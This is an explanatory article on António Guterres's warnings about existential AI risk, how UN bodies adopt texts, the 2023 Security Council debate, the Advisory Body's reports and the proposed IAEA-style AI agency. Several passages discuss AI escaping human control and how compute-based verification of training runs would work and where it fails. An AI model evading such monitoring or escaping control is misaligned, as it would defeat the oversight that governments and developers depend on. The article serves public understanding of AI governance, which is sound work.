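# António Guterres's warnings about existential AI risk and what UN member states adopted

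## What a UN Secretary-General can propose and what governments can adopt

António Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, became Secretary-General of the United Nations in January 2017 and leaves office on 31 December 2026. From June 2023 he publicly repeated scientists' warnings that artificial intelligence could threaten human survival. On 16 September 2026 he told reporters in New York that the world "faces three existential threats", listing "runaway artificial intelligence" before the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. The full sentence is in *Guterres Names AI Control-Loss Among Current Existential Threats Facing Humanity* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Researchers use "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Guterres uses "existential" more loosely, applying it to inequality as well.

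In March 2024 the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat and a vote, adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development. According to the Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025), the resolution built on an earlier framework from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The concerns it lists behind that framework are inequality, human rights, division and violence, and they do not include human survival.

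Guterres's speeches differ from the texts governments adopted partly because of the UN's rules. A Secretary-General can change his wording overnight, but governments have to negotiate theirs with one another, and the text they agree on has a different status.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

The warning that Guterres took up came from outside the UN. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

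*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) adds that the organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, that professors from Chinese universities signed, and that no leader of Meta did. Angela Kane, formerly the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, was another signatory.

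The one-sentence statement gives no probability or date, does not explain how extinction would happen, and proposes no remedy. The organisers kept it short to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks and to see how many others shared it. It shows that many of the people best placed to judge took the danger seriously, but not how large the danger is. The case for new institutions appears only in the press release, in remarks by the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, who drew the parallel with international cooperation on nuclear risks. The other signatories did not sign those remarks.

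*UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* (Massoud, 2023) reported that Guterres cited the warning less than two weeks later. He spoke of a new international body in the same briefing.

### The powers of the office

Chapter XV of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, covers the Secretary-General and his staff in five short articles. Under Article 97, the General Assembly appoints him on the recommendation of the Security Council, the fifteen-member body responsible for peace and security. The Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto a candidate. Article 97 also makes him the organisation's "chief administrative officer". Article 98 requires him to attend the meetings of the main UN bodies in that role, carry out the tasks they give him and report to the Assembly once a year.

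Article 100 protects the Secretary-General's independence. He and his staff may not take instructions from any government, and governments agree not to try to influence them. This is why he can make public statements that no large power has authorised.

Beyond his administrative duties, the Secretary-General may use Article 99 of the UN Charter to bring to the Security Council's attention any matter which "in his opinion" may threaten international peace and security. He needs nobody's permission to do this, but Council members decide whether to take the matter further, and nothing in the chapter gives him a vote or lets him make rules for states. The United Kingdom, rather than Guterres, convened the Council's first debate on AI in July 2023, and he thanked it in his speech.

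Guterres can still do a good deal on his own authority. At a press briefing on 12 June 2023, transcribed in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he presented a policy brief on disinformation and announced that he would appoint a scientific advisory board within days and create an expert body on AI later in the year. He also promised a code of conduct for digital platforms, a set of voluntary principles which he would issue himself and which was "not something to be approved by the General Assembly". But when a reporter asked him to expand on the idea of an AI agency resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), he said that "only Member States can create it, not the Secretariat" (the permanent staff he heads).

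Guterres faced the same limit three years later. In July 2026, he said he would urge the General Assembly to create a Global Fund for AI that would pay for skills, data and computing power in poorer countries, according to Khaleej Times' *World must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future, warns UN chief* (2026).

### Kinds of document and their force

News reports often attribute a document to "the UN" without saying which part of the UN they mean. To tell what governments have accepted, readers need to know who decided the wording and what states committed to.

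| Document | Who settles the wording | What governments take on |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | The Secretary-General | Nothing |
| Policy brief | The Secretary-General and his staff | Nothing; the brief contains proposals for them to consider |
| Expert report | The experts | Nothing, even where governments set up the expert group |
| Chair's summary | Whoever presides over a meeting | Nothing; a delegation may disown it |
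| General Assembly resolution | The member states | A political commitment, with legal force only on a few internal matters |
| Security Council decision | The fifteen Council members | A legal duty for every UN member |
| Treaty | The states that negotiate it | A legal duty for each state that joins |

Expert reports are the easiest documents to mistake for positions that governments have adopted. In 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts who assess existing research for governments, warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". The words appear in *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a page from UNRIC, one of the UN's information centres. The General Assembly created the panel, but governments that voted for it did not thereby endorse its findings. A chair's summary can be misread in a similar way, because the chair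 may record a view that many delegations voiced and the others can still say they never agreed to it.

Resolutions are texts that governments negotiate and then agree or vote on. Under Article 10 of the Charter, the General Assembly makes recommendations, and the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* states that these do not legally bind member states. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly* lists the exceptions: the UN's regular budget, elections to certain UN bodies, and the admission, suspension or expulsion of members. On AI, the Assembly can set up a panel, call an annual meeting and fund both, but it cannot oblige a government to license AI developers or a company to test a model. It created the Scientific Panel in 2025 at Guterres's request, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*.

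In September 2024, governments adopted the Pact for the Future and its annex on digital cooperation, the Global Digital Compact, as a General Assembly resolution, not as treaties, although the titles sound like those of treaties.

Unlike General Assembly resolutions, Security Council decisions bind all UN members under Article 25 of the Charter. In September 2001, after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council used that authority to impose counter-terrorism duties on every state. A substantive decision needs nine votes and no veto, and the United States and China, home to the leading AI companies, each have veto power.

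Treaties need no such permission, but they bind only the states that choose to join. A country that dislikes the result can stay out.

### How the Assembly adopts a text

A proposal by the Secretary-General has no formal standing in the Assembly until a government adopts it as its own. The United Nations' *Action Phase*, part of a guide for organisers of student simulations, sets out the procedure. Only member states or the Assembly's president can formally submit ("table") a draft for decision. A state usually writes the first version, sometimes working from recommendations in a report by the Secretary-General, and the Secretariat may help if the state asks. From then on the text belongs to its sponsors, who decide which changes to accept and can withdraw the draft as long as nobody has proposed an amendment.

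Some drafts go straight to the plenary, the Assembly's full formal meeting, while others first go through one of six Main Committees. Every member state sits on each committee, and the agenda is divided among them by subject, with disarmament going to the First Committee. A committee recommends a draft and the plenary then decides on it, often weeks later, so the same resolution can have two sets of voting figures. Only the plenary decision marks its adoption by the General Assembly. If a draft would cost money, the Secretary-General must estimate the amount, and the budget committee must examine that estimate before the Assembly acts.

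According to the United Nations, roughly 80 per cent of resolutions pass by consensus, meaning that nobody asks for a vote. This falls short of unanimity, because a state may let a text pass despite disliking parts of it and explain its reservations afterwards. The argument for consensus is that governments are more likely to carry out a recommendation if they have accepted its wording. That sounds plausible, but the guide offers no figures on compliance.

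One formal objection is enough to block consensus, and the United Nations openly acknowledges that delegations use this power to extract concessions. A sponsor who wants all 193 states to agree will weaken or drop a sentence to satisfy a handful of them. Powerful governments have a further reason to like consensus, because in a vote each counts for no more than the smallest member.

This leverage is limited because the other states can call a vote and win it if a minority pushes too hard. Concessions already in the text may then disappear, so the delegations that secured them will press the holdout to give way. How much a single state can extract depends on how badly the sponsors want unity and whether they would prefer a stronger text with some votes against it.

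When the Assembly does vote, a simple majority is normally enough, but certain questions, including the maintenance of international peace and security, require two thirds. Abstentions are not counted, so a resolution can pass with the support of well under half the membership. The minutes give the totals and, if the vote is recorded, each country's position. Under the rules of many UN meetings, any delegation may request a recorded vote.

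Recorded votes are better evidence than consensus texts of what each state opposes. States may have argued over a phrase while negotiating a consensus text, but if the objecting state got the phrase removed, the final document doesn't show the disagreement.

### The agency that Guterres had in mind

The IAEA, which Guterres held up as a possible model, is based on its own treaty, the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956). States approved the Statute on 23 October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957. Entry into force required ratification by eighteen states, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under the Statute, the agency promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, draws up safety standards and applies "safeguards", which are checks that nuclear material and equipment do not go to military use.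 If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of member states. If the Board finds non-compliance, it informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

Joining the IAEA does not by itself open a country's nuclear sites to those inspectors. Under its Statute, the agency applies safeguards only to projects it assists or when the states concerned request them. A wider duty came later, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. FDD's *International Atomic Energy Agency* (2021), a monograph from a Washington think tank, explains that the treaty requires its members without nuclear weapons to conclude a "comprehensive safeguards agreement" with the agency. By 30 June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, and 144 of those had also accepted an additional protocol,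 which gives inspectors broader access. The agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its nuclear safety work lacks a comparable basis in treaty obligations, as the Carnegie Endowment (2017) observed, and so depends more on the politics between governments and the agency's staff.

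## 2023: Guterres repeats the extinction warning and favours an agency like the IAEA

The idea of an AI counterpart to the IAEA came up on 12 June 2023, at a press briefing Guterres had called about disinformation. He opened his prepared remarks with AI but did not mention an agency in them. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that alarm over generative AI (systems that produce text, images and sound) was "loudest from the developers who designed it". He said these scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on a par with the risk of nuclear war", and added, "We must take those warnings seriously."

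When Guterres paraphrased the extinction statement, he dropped its mention of pandemics and replaced "extinction" with "existential threat". He also compared the danger of AI with that of nuclear war, whereas the signatories had compared only the priority each deserves. Someone who thinks AI is much less likely than nuclear war to kill everyone could sign the original but could hardly endorse his paraphrase. However, he attributed the claim to the scientists, and he could take their warning seriously without believing that the worst outcome was likely.

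The passage was three sentences long. Guterres then said that generative AI "must not distract us from the damage digital technology is already doing", and he spent most of the rest of the statement on hate speech, false information and the business models of social media platforms. He named three responses to the AI danger: the Global Digital Compact, a policy brief called *A New Agenda for Peace*, and an "Accord on the global governance of AI". Governments later negotiated the compact, and he published the policy brief in July. He did not mention the accord in his speeches to the Security Council in July, the General Assembly in September or the British AI summit in November.

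### What he said about the agency in June

Edith Lederer of the Associated Press asked whether the UN should convene a worldwide discussion of AI by the time leaders gathered in New York that September. Guterres was reluctant, saying that a member state had already announced an AI summit for that year and that the UN would not compete with it. He listed the expert groups he planned to set up, then said he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, which he said "several sectors" had already discussed.

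When a reporter asked him to expand, Guterres repeated that the decision lay with member states. He said he liked the model because the IAEA was "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" and had "some regulatory functions", even if limited ones. He did not say what an AI agency would inspect, which companies or countries would have to admit its staff, or what would happen if it found a breach.

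Part of the impetus came from the AI industry. When a CBS News reporter mentioned an OpenAI proposal to involve a UN agency, Guterres replied that the company's chief executive and several other experts had recently joined a meeting of his senior managers. He found it interesting that the people leading AI development were the first to say that regulation was needed. He was also a little wary of them, saying "it's not clear what exactly some of them mean".

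His other answers do not fit well with the idea of a nuclear-style inspectorate. He told a reporter from NPR, the American public radio network, that it was "practically impossible" to write a solid set of rules for AI because norms set today "will probably be outdated tomorrow". He thought binding international law was possible where governments could agree on red lines, and gave autonomous weapons as an example. For much of the rest, he wanted "soft law", meaning norms and codes of conduct that governments, companies, scientists and civil society would keep revising together. An agency could be useful in such an arrangement, but mainly as a source of expertise, because it would have few fixed rules to enforce.

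Some technology executives had called for a pause in AI development. Guterres said it was "an interesting idea" but did not think it would solve the problem, because in his view pauses often end with everything going on as before.

When James Bays of Al Jazeera asked for his own assessment of AI, Guterres said it offered immense opportunities in areas such as health and education. But he said it also had "a serious problem, which is the possible removal of human agency", and he called that "the central question". He wanted to prevent a development that "creates a monster that nobody will be able to control".

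That is close to what many AI researchers call loss of control, which a few of them think could end in human extinction. Guterres did not say that it could. He also used "human agency" more broadly, having spoken minutes earlier of weapons "able to kill without human agency". Someone can believe that humans must keep the final say over machines, on the battlefield and elsewhere, without having a view on whether AI could wipe them out. The record of the briefing therefore contains the scientists' claim about human survival and Guterres's own claim about human control.

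### The speech to the Security Council

Five weeks later Guterres repeated both claims to the Security Council. The United Kingdom, which held the Council's presidency that month, had announced the meeting in its *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023) as a "briefing" on AI's opportunities and risks for international peace and security. At a briefing, invited speakers inform the Council and its members respond.

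In his speech of 18 July, published as *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres said that the creators of generative AI had warned of "much bigger, potentially catastrophic and existential risks" ahead. He again attributed the warning to the people who build the technology. In his next sentence he went further than he had in the June statement, saying that without action on these risks, "we are derelict in our responsibilities to present and future generations". By calling inaction a failure of responsibility, he treated the risks as real, or at least as real enough to create a duty.

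He tied that duty to the UN Charter, whose preamble commits the organisation to saving "succeeding generations from the scourge of war". Guterres read the concern for succeeding generations as "a clear mandate" for the UN to bring everyone together against long-term global risks, and added that "AI poses just such a risk". His argument stretches a phrase about war to cover a technology that companies build mostly for civilian use. If governments accepted it, the UN would have a basis for acting on AI dangers that are decades away and involve no armed conflict. He made this claim in his own name, but a "long-term global risk" could be something short of extinction.

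Much of the speech dealt with people misusing AI. He warned that terrorists, criminals or governments could use it to cause "horrific levels of death and destruction", and that attackers were already using it in cyberattacks on UN peacekeeping and humanitarian operations. He called the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons, biotechnology, neurotechnology and robotics "deeply alarming". He also urged governments to agree that humans must always keep control of nuclear weapons, which applied his earlier call for human agency to one class of weapon.

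The agency proposal returned in a wider form. Guterres welcomed "calls from some Member States" (he did not name them) for a new UN entity, and he now gave three examples of what might inspire it:

- the IAEA, as in June;
- the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency through which governments agree on technical standards for air travel and then apply them at home;
- the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published climate research for governments and regulates nothing.

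The new entity would help countries benefit from AI, reduce its risks, and "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". It would also gather expertise for governments that lack it and could support research on AI tools for development. This pairing of promotion with oversight resembles the IAEA's. But the three models would require very different commitments from governments. A country that would never let inspectors into its data centres might still pay for a panel that summarises research. The longer list of models therefore made the proposal easier to welcome, but left it less clear what its supporters had agreed to.

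Guterres gave three reasons why governing AI would be complicated: powerful models were already widely available, AI tools could cross borders almost without trace (unlike nuclear material), and private companies led the field. The first two also complicate the IAEA analogy, which experts examined over the following year. As a first step, he promised an advisory board that would report on the options by the end of 2023.

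### How Council members replied

*Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), the Council's record of the meeting, contains statements by all fifteen members and two outside experts. One of the experts, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave the bluntest warning. He said that both near-term and long-term AI "carry a risk of causing human extinction", because people had found no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses. For the long term, he added, nobody had given a superintelligent system any practical reason to protect humankind, and finding one might take decades. He suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI.

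The other expert was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. His company's chief executive had signed the extinction statement seven weeks earlier, but Clark did not mention extinction. He spoke about misuse, such as making biological weapons, and about systems behaving in ways their developers had not foreseen. He mainly asked for reliable tests, because there were no standards yet for checking the most advanced systems for dangerous abilities. He argued that regulation would fail if it began with "grand policy ideas" and had no measurements behind it.

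Among the fifteen governments, only Mozambique discussed whether AI itself might be an existential risk. Its deputy foreign minister said that some models had shown capabilities beyond the understanding and control of their creators, with "the potential for catastrophic outcomes". If "credible evidence" of an existential risk emerged, he said, governments would have to negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI. Though conditional, this was a firmer commitment than anything Guterres had asked for. The deputy minister did not say what would count as credible evidence or who would judge it.

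Ecuador's ambassador also used the word "existential", about the use of robots in war. He raised the problem of alignment, which he explained as making sure that what AI discovers "will serve us rather than destroy us", and called for a legally binding international framework. Albania's representative described some people who had warned of risks to civilisation as "more alarmist", but he thought the speed of AI development did raise serious questions.

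The largest powers focused on other issues. Jeffrey DeLaurentis, speaking for the United States, warned of disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights abuses. He described American measures that were mostly voluntary: risk guidelines for companies, a blueprint for an AI bill of rights, and a proposed political declaration on military AI that he invited other states to endorse. He welcomed further Council discussions but did not respond to the idea of a new entity.

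The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, who chaired the opening of the meeting, said that AI could help states and armed groups seeking weapons of mass destruction and could also help stop them. His government wanted to build on existing forums, and he listed eight, including UNESCO, the Group of 20 and the Group of Seven's Hiroshima process on AI. He announced that the United Kingdom would hold the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn.

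China came closer to Guterres's position on keeping AI under human control. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that governments must ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people can "press the pause button at critical moments". He supported a central coordinating role for the UN and said that many of the Secretary-General's proposals deserved study. He also wanted each country to be free to regulate AI according to its national conditions, and he accused unnamed developed countries of forming "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing the technological progress of others. A coordinating role for the UN would suit all of these aims, but an agency with the right to inspect Chinese laboratories might not, and Zhang did not say that China wanted one.

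Only Russia rejected the proposal outright, or at least its stronger versions. "We are opposed to establishing supranational oversight bodies for AI," said its representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, who also objected to states imposing their AI rules beyond their borders. He doubted that the Council should be discussing AI at all. He argued that experts first had to establish what the risks were, which would probably take years, and that specialised forums were already working on military uses. He wanted governments rather than companies to lead regulation, but thought universal agreements had to come from equal and sovereign states.

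Brazil shared some of Russia's doubts about the venue but not its hostility to oversight. Its ambassador read out a paragraph written by ChatGPT, pointed out its imprecisions, and argued that it would be premature to see AI mainly as a security matter. He preferred to discuss it in the General Assembly. Ghana's representative agreed and said he supported the Secretary-General's efforts on the policy brief. Both countries were serving temporary terms on the Council, without a veto, so they had an obvious interest in moving the subject elsewhere. Even so, rules for a technology that every country uses are more likely to hold if every country helped write them.

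Several other members wanted international rules. Gabon called for a UN regulatory framework with "appropriate control mechanisms", and Malta called for a global agreement on common standards. The United Arab Emirates urged governments to agree on rules "before it is too late", but warned that overregulation would hold back emerging economies. France called the UN an "irreplaceable framework" and looked to the Summit of the Future, the leaders' meeting planned for September 2024, to draw up standards.

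None of the Council's fifteen members endorsed the new entity by name. Their silence is weaker evidence than Russia's refusal, because delegations usually bring prepared statements to such meetings and no text before them required them to take a position. Still, if Guterres was counting on member states to call for the entity, the Council was a good place for them to do so.

The Council adopted nothing at the meeting except its agenda. It had no draft resolution before it and took no vote. The UN's published summary of the discussion, *Artificial Intelligence*, includes Yi Zeng's extinction warning. It also includes Guterres's remarks on hate speech, surveillance and how quickly ChatGPT gained users, but omits his sentence on existential risks and his proposal for a new entity.

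### From the peace agenda to the General Assembly

Two days after the Council meeting, Guterres presented the brief *A New Agenda for Peace* (2023), his contribution to preparations for the Summit of the Future. AI was one of its many subjects. Global Issues' *UN chief unveils new vision for peace across a ‘multipolar world’* (2023) placed AI and autonomous weapons under the fourth of the brief's five priorities, preventing the weaponisation of new technologies.

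He had given the Council a preview of the brief's recommendations on AI. It would ask governments to write national strategies for responsible design and use, negotiate norms for military AI, agree on a framework for overseeing AI in counter-terrorism, and conclude a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026. None of these recommendations would set up the new entity or deal with the danger that AI's creators had warned of, a system that its own developers can no longer control. When Guterres introduced the brief, he did speak of existential risk, but in the passage on nuclear weapons.

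Near the beginning of his annual address to the General Assembly on 19 September, Guterres said that the world faced "a host of existential threats – from the climate crisis to disruptive technologies". This time he did not attribute the claim to anyone. The wording looks bolder than that of June and July, but "disruptive technologies" is a loose category, and he applied "existential" to a list of global troubles. He called climate change "the most immediate threat to our future".

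Guterres turned to AI itself much later in the speech, under the heading of human rights. He said generative AI held much promise but might also lead humanity "across a Rubicon and into more danger than we can control". The image suggests something irreversible, which is close to what researchers mean by existential risk, but he did not specify the danger. In July he had reported that AI's creators warned of existential risks, whereas in September he reported only that some of them were "calling for greater regulation". As he had in June, he then turned back to the present, saying that many dangers of digital technology "are not looming. They are here." His examples were inequality, disinformation, surveillance and the mass collection of personal data.

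Guterres also described a more limited agency in September than in July. In July he had welcomed calls for a UN entity that would administer monitoring. In September he said that "some have called for consideration of a new global entity" that could give governments information and expertise. He no longer said that he welcomed the idea, and he left monitoring out of the description. He again listed the IAEA, the aviation agency and the climate panel, but the function he described fitted the climate panel best. He said the UN was ready to host discussions, "depending on the decisions of Member States".

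Some of this may have an innocent explanation. Guterres was about to appoint the Advisory Body to study the options, and announcing the answer beforehand would have looked odd. No Council member had taken up the stronger version in July, either. It is unclear from the speech whether either of these factors influenced him, or which mattered more.

Some press coverage overstated Guterres's position. The Washington Times (2023) reported that world leaders should "quickly consider" creating an organisation akin to the IAEA, and called this a key message of the address. The transcript supports "consider", but Guterres attributed the call to others, named the IAEA as one of three models and attached no urgency to an agency in particular. His position had become more tentative between June and September, but readers who followed it through headlines would have thought it had become firmer.

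Three days after Guterres spoke, Oliver Dowden, the British deputy prime minister, gave the same Assembly the warning about control in plainer terms. He said that his country's summit would look at protecting "humanity's future" from the risk of "losing control of the machines", according to LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023). At least one government was planning a conference around such dangers, so caution at the UN was not simply due to governments being unwilling to hear about them.

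### Bletchley Park

By the time that conference met, Guterres had distanced himself from the subject. On 26 October he launched the Advisory Body in New York with remarks published as *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*. "Without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios", he said, it was clear that malicious use of AI could undermine trust in institutions, weaken social cohesion and threaten democracy. He did not call the scenarios false, but the phrase is normally dismissive, and in June he had told reporters to take the scientists' warnings seriously.

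The AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. That day the organisers published an agreement between 28 countries and the European Union that acknowledged a "need for international action", Business Recorder reported. Guterres spoke on the second day. Few political audiences would have been more willing to discuss catastrophic risk, but the text of his speech, *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit*, contains neither "extinction" nor "existential".

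He divided his concerns into three groups. Under "today's threats" he criticised companies for releasing powerful models with little thought for safety, and listed what could follow: criminals or terrorists might misuse the technology, it might undermine security or reliable information, "people could lose control of it", or it might develop in unintended directions. In June he had called loss of control the central question, but now he listed it as one of several present dangers. People who worry about loss of control often have future systems in mind.

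His second group, long-term harms, covered disrupted job markets, the loss of cultural diversity, tensions over the concentration of AI and chip production in a few places, new AI-enabled weapons, and the malicious combination of AI with biotechnology. The last could in principle kill enormous numbers of people, but he did not indicate the scale.

His third concern was inequality, about which he was most definite. "This is not a risk; it's a reality," he said, citing a report in which 21 of the 25 countries least prepared for AI were African. The difference in evidence probably explains much of what he chose to emphasise that year. He could document inequality with a ranking and point to people already suffering from disinformation, but for the existential danger he had only experts' judgement about systems nobody had yet built. Many of the governments he answers to also had more reason to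 worry about being left out of AI than about being destroyed by it.

He called for "global oversight", without which he saw "a real risk of incoherence and gaps", and for "a sustained, structured conversation", but he did not ask for an agency. The headline of UN News' *At UK’s AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023) is stronger than the speech, which does not weigh the risks of AI against its rewards in that way. He returned to the idea of human agency, noting broad agreement across more than a hundred sets of ethical principles that humans should oversee AI applications and be able to shut them down.

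The Advisory Body had taken over what remained of the agency proposal. Guterres told the summit that its first task was to examine "models of technology governance that have worked in the past" and identify forms that could work for AI. Its preliminary recommendations were due by the end of the year and would inform negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Guterres the same day and welcomed the new body, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Secretary-General of the United Nations António Guterres* (2023). Sunak expected its 2024 recommendations to draw on the summit's discussions and on a "State of the Science" report that the United Kingdom had proposed on the risks of the most advanced AI.

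## October 2023 to September 2024: the agency proposal is studied and set aside

Guterres passed the agency idea to the Advisory Body but left its members free not to pursue it. Under their terms of reference, they were to follow the first report, promised for the end of 2023, with a second by 31 August 2024, which "may provide detailed recommendations" on the functions, form and timelines of a new international agency. Members also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to "fully respect" the prerogatives of countries, regions and industry in governing AI. An inspectorate would be hard to reconcile with that last requirement, because its staff would have to enter company premises and check governments' declarations.

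Guterres chose the advisory body's 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the UN's web page *Governing AI for Humanity*. They worked in government, business, universities and civil society but served in a personal capacity. One of them was Yi Zeng, who had told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. The body's reports give the majority view, and no member had to agree with every point.

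### Functions before institutions

The members released their interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 21 December 2023. The UN (2023) announced that the body "suggests tasks for a potential institution". The members had looked at eleven existing organisations, including all three that Guterres had named in July: the IAEA, the civil aviation agency and the climate panel. They decided that AI had too many uses and stakeholders for governments to copy any of them exactly. They described seven functions that one or several institutions could carry out, without recommending a single model. These functions ranged from the least binding, scanning for new risks and building scientific agreement, to the most binding, writing norms and holding states and companies to them.

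A table in the interim report gives an estimated setup time for each task. Regular scientific assessments could begin within 6 to 12 months. Enforcement, an emergency response capacity with "off-switches", and monitoring and verification would each take more than 36 months. Even if governments had started on the day of publication, they could not have had a verification scheme before the last days of Guterres's term.

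The members did not oppose a strong institution. They wrote that rogue AI escaping control "cannot be ruled out", and they did not rule out the need for binding global rules with enforcement. But they found no consensus on how to assess or address the risks of AI, and they noted disagreement over whether an existential threat could be assessed at all.

### The answer in September 2024

The body published its final report, the second titled *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), on 19 September 2024 (UN, 2024). By then its members had received more than 250 written submissions and held 18 specialist sessions with over 500 participants. They wrote of the proposed agency in the report, "we do not currently recommend establishing such an agency".

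The members gave two reasons, which they did not rank, for setting the agency proposal aside. Nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and governments had shown little appetite for "an expensive new organization". The first reason is a little odd, because examining the case for an agency was part of the members' brief. They also said they had considered what could realistically be achieved within a year. An inspectorate could not have met that standard, because they estimated that verification was more than three years away.

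The advisory body's choice of which dangers to study also weakened the case for an agency, because the argument for an international inspectorate rests largely on longer-term dangers that the body left out. Its members had met people who feared extinction, and a footnote in the final report cites the extinction statement of May 2023. They replied that they did not know whether a very good or a very bad future was more likely, and would concentrate on near-term opportunities and risks.

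The members did say when governments might need to think again. If the risks became "more serious, and more concentrated", a stronger institution might become necessary. They suggested three possible thresholds:

- the prospect of someone developing AI systems that nobody can control or contain;
- the use of systems that investigators cannot trace back to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", which they said was not present in the systems of the day.

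These thresholds are open to interpretation. The heads of three leading AI companies had signed a warning about extinction in 2023, so one could argue that the "prospect" of uncontrollable AI already existed. A sceptical government could answer that a prospect means evidence from a working system. The members left member states to decide whether to begin a formal process, and suggested that a new scientific panel could commission research on the question in the meantime. They acknowledged the danger of this approach, warning that if governments waited for a threat to emerge, "any response will come too late".

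### What an inspector would count

AI is harder to inspect than the nuclear materials the IAEA monitors. Nuclear energy depends on particular materials and well-understood processes, and states control much of what is needed. An inspector can measure a stock of uranium and compare the result with what the government declared. The core of an AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which anyone with access can copy. Guterres had raised this problem in July 2023, when he said that AI tools could move around the world leaving very little trace. The IAEA's bargain concerned weapons that are expensive to build and difficult to hide, but the Advisory Body wrote that the weaponisation of AI "promises to be neither".

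Defenders of the analogy reply that inspectors should count the hardware. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes four institutions that would depend on controlling computing power, including an international AI agency and a treaty on advanced chips. The most capable models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, running for months in data centres that are hard to conceal. Computing power would be measured in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. Belfield's threshold for extra scrutiny is a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about a fifth of that.

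The checks would become more intrusive over time. At first, a company would only have to tell its government before starting a large training run. Later, auditors would receive anonymised usage reports from the biggest data centres. They might also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, an idea Belfield takes from work by Shavit in 2023. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run, which the auditor could detect without seeing the content of the computation. Eventually inspectors would visit the sites, look for tampered chips, and compare what they found with the usage reports.

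AI hardware should be easier to control than nuclear equipment on one measure, the number of manufacturers. Belfield reports that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' control list, whereas only one to three companies carry out many steps in making advanced chips.

This deals well with the problem that software leaves no trace, at least while a model is being trained. It deals less well with another difference that Guterres named in July 2023, that powerful models are already widely available, because counting chips does nothing about copies already in circulation. It also doesn't prevent theft. Belfield, citing research by RAND, an American think tank, says that no company yet met the third of five security levels, the one likely to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. A company could therefore declare a training run, pass every inspection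 and still have the model stolen.

Falling costs are a further difficulty for hardware controls. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given standard drops about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. Belfield expects the threshold for scrutiny to rise over time so that it catches only the few largest systems. Together, these trends mean that developers whom nobody inspects could soon reproduce an ability that first appeared in an inspected system. Hardware controls might therefore give governments a few years' warning of a dangerous ability, but they would not contain it permanently.

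Belfield also acknowledges that the proposals assume better models will keep requiring much more computing power. The case for the whole scheme would be much weaker if that stopped being true, or if developers found more efficient methods or learned to spread training across many small sites.

### Whose consent an agency would need

The third difference Guterres named was the leading role of private companies. Even if governments sign a treaty, inspectors still need a national law that requires companies to admit them. Belfield therefore starts with domestic regulation and later adds an international agency to harmonise and check the national systems. Belfield considers private ownership less of an obstacle than it seems, because only the five to ten largest companies would need monitoring.

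The harder task is to persuade governments to join. The IAEA offered countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for guarantees that they would not use it for weapons. Belfield's equivalent is access to chips. A state without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced ones. This is a strong incentive for countries that have to buy their chips abroad, but it puts much less pressure on the United States, which, along with Japan and the Netherlands, was already restricting chip sales to China in 2023. China might see the offer as a continuation of those export controls.

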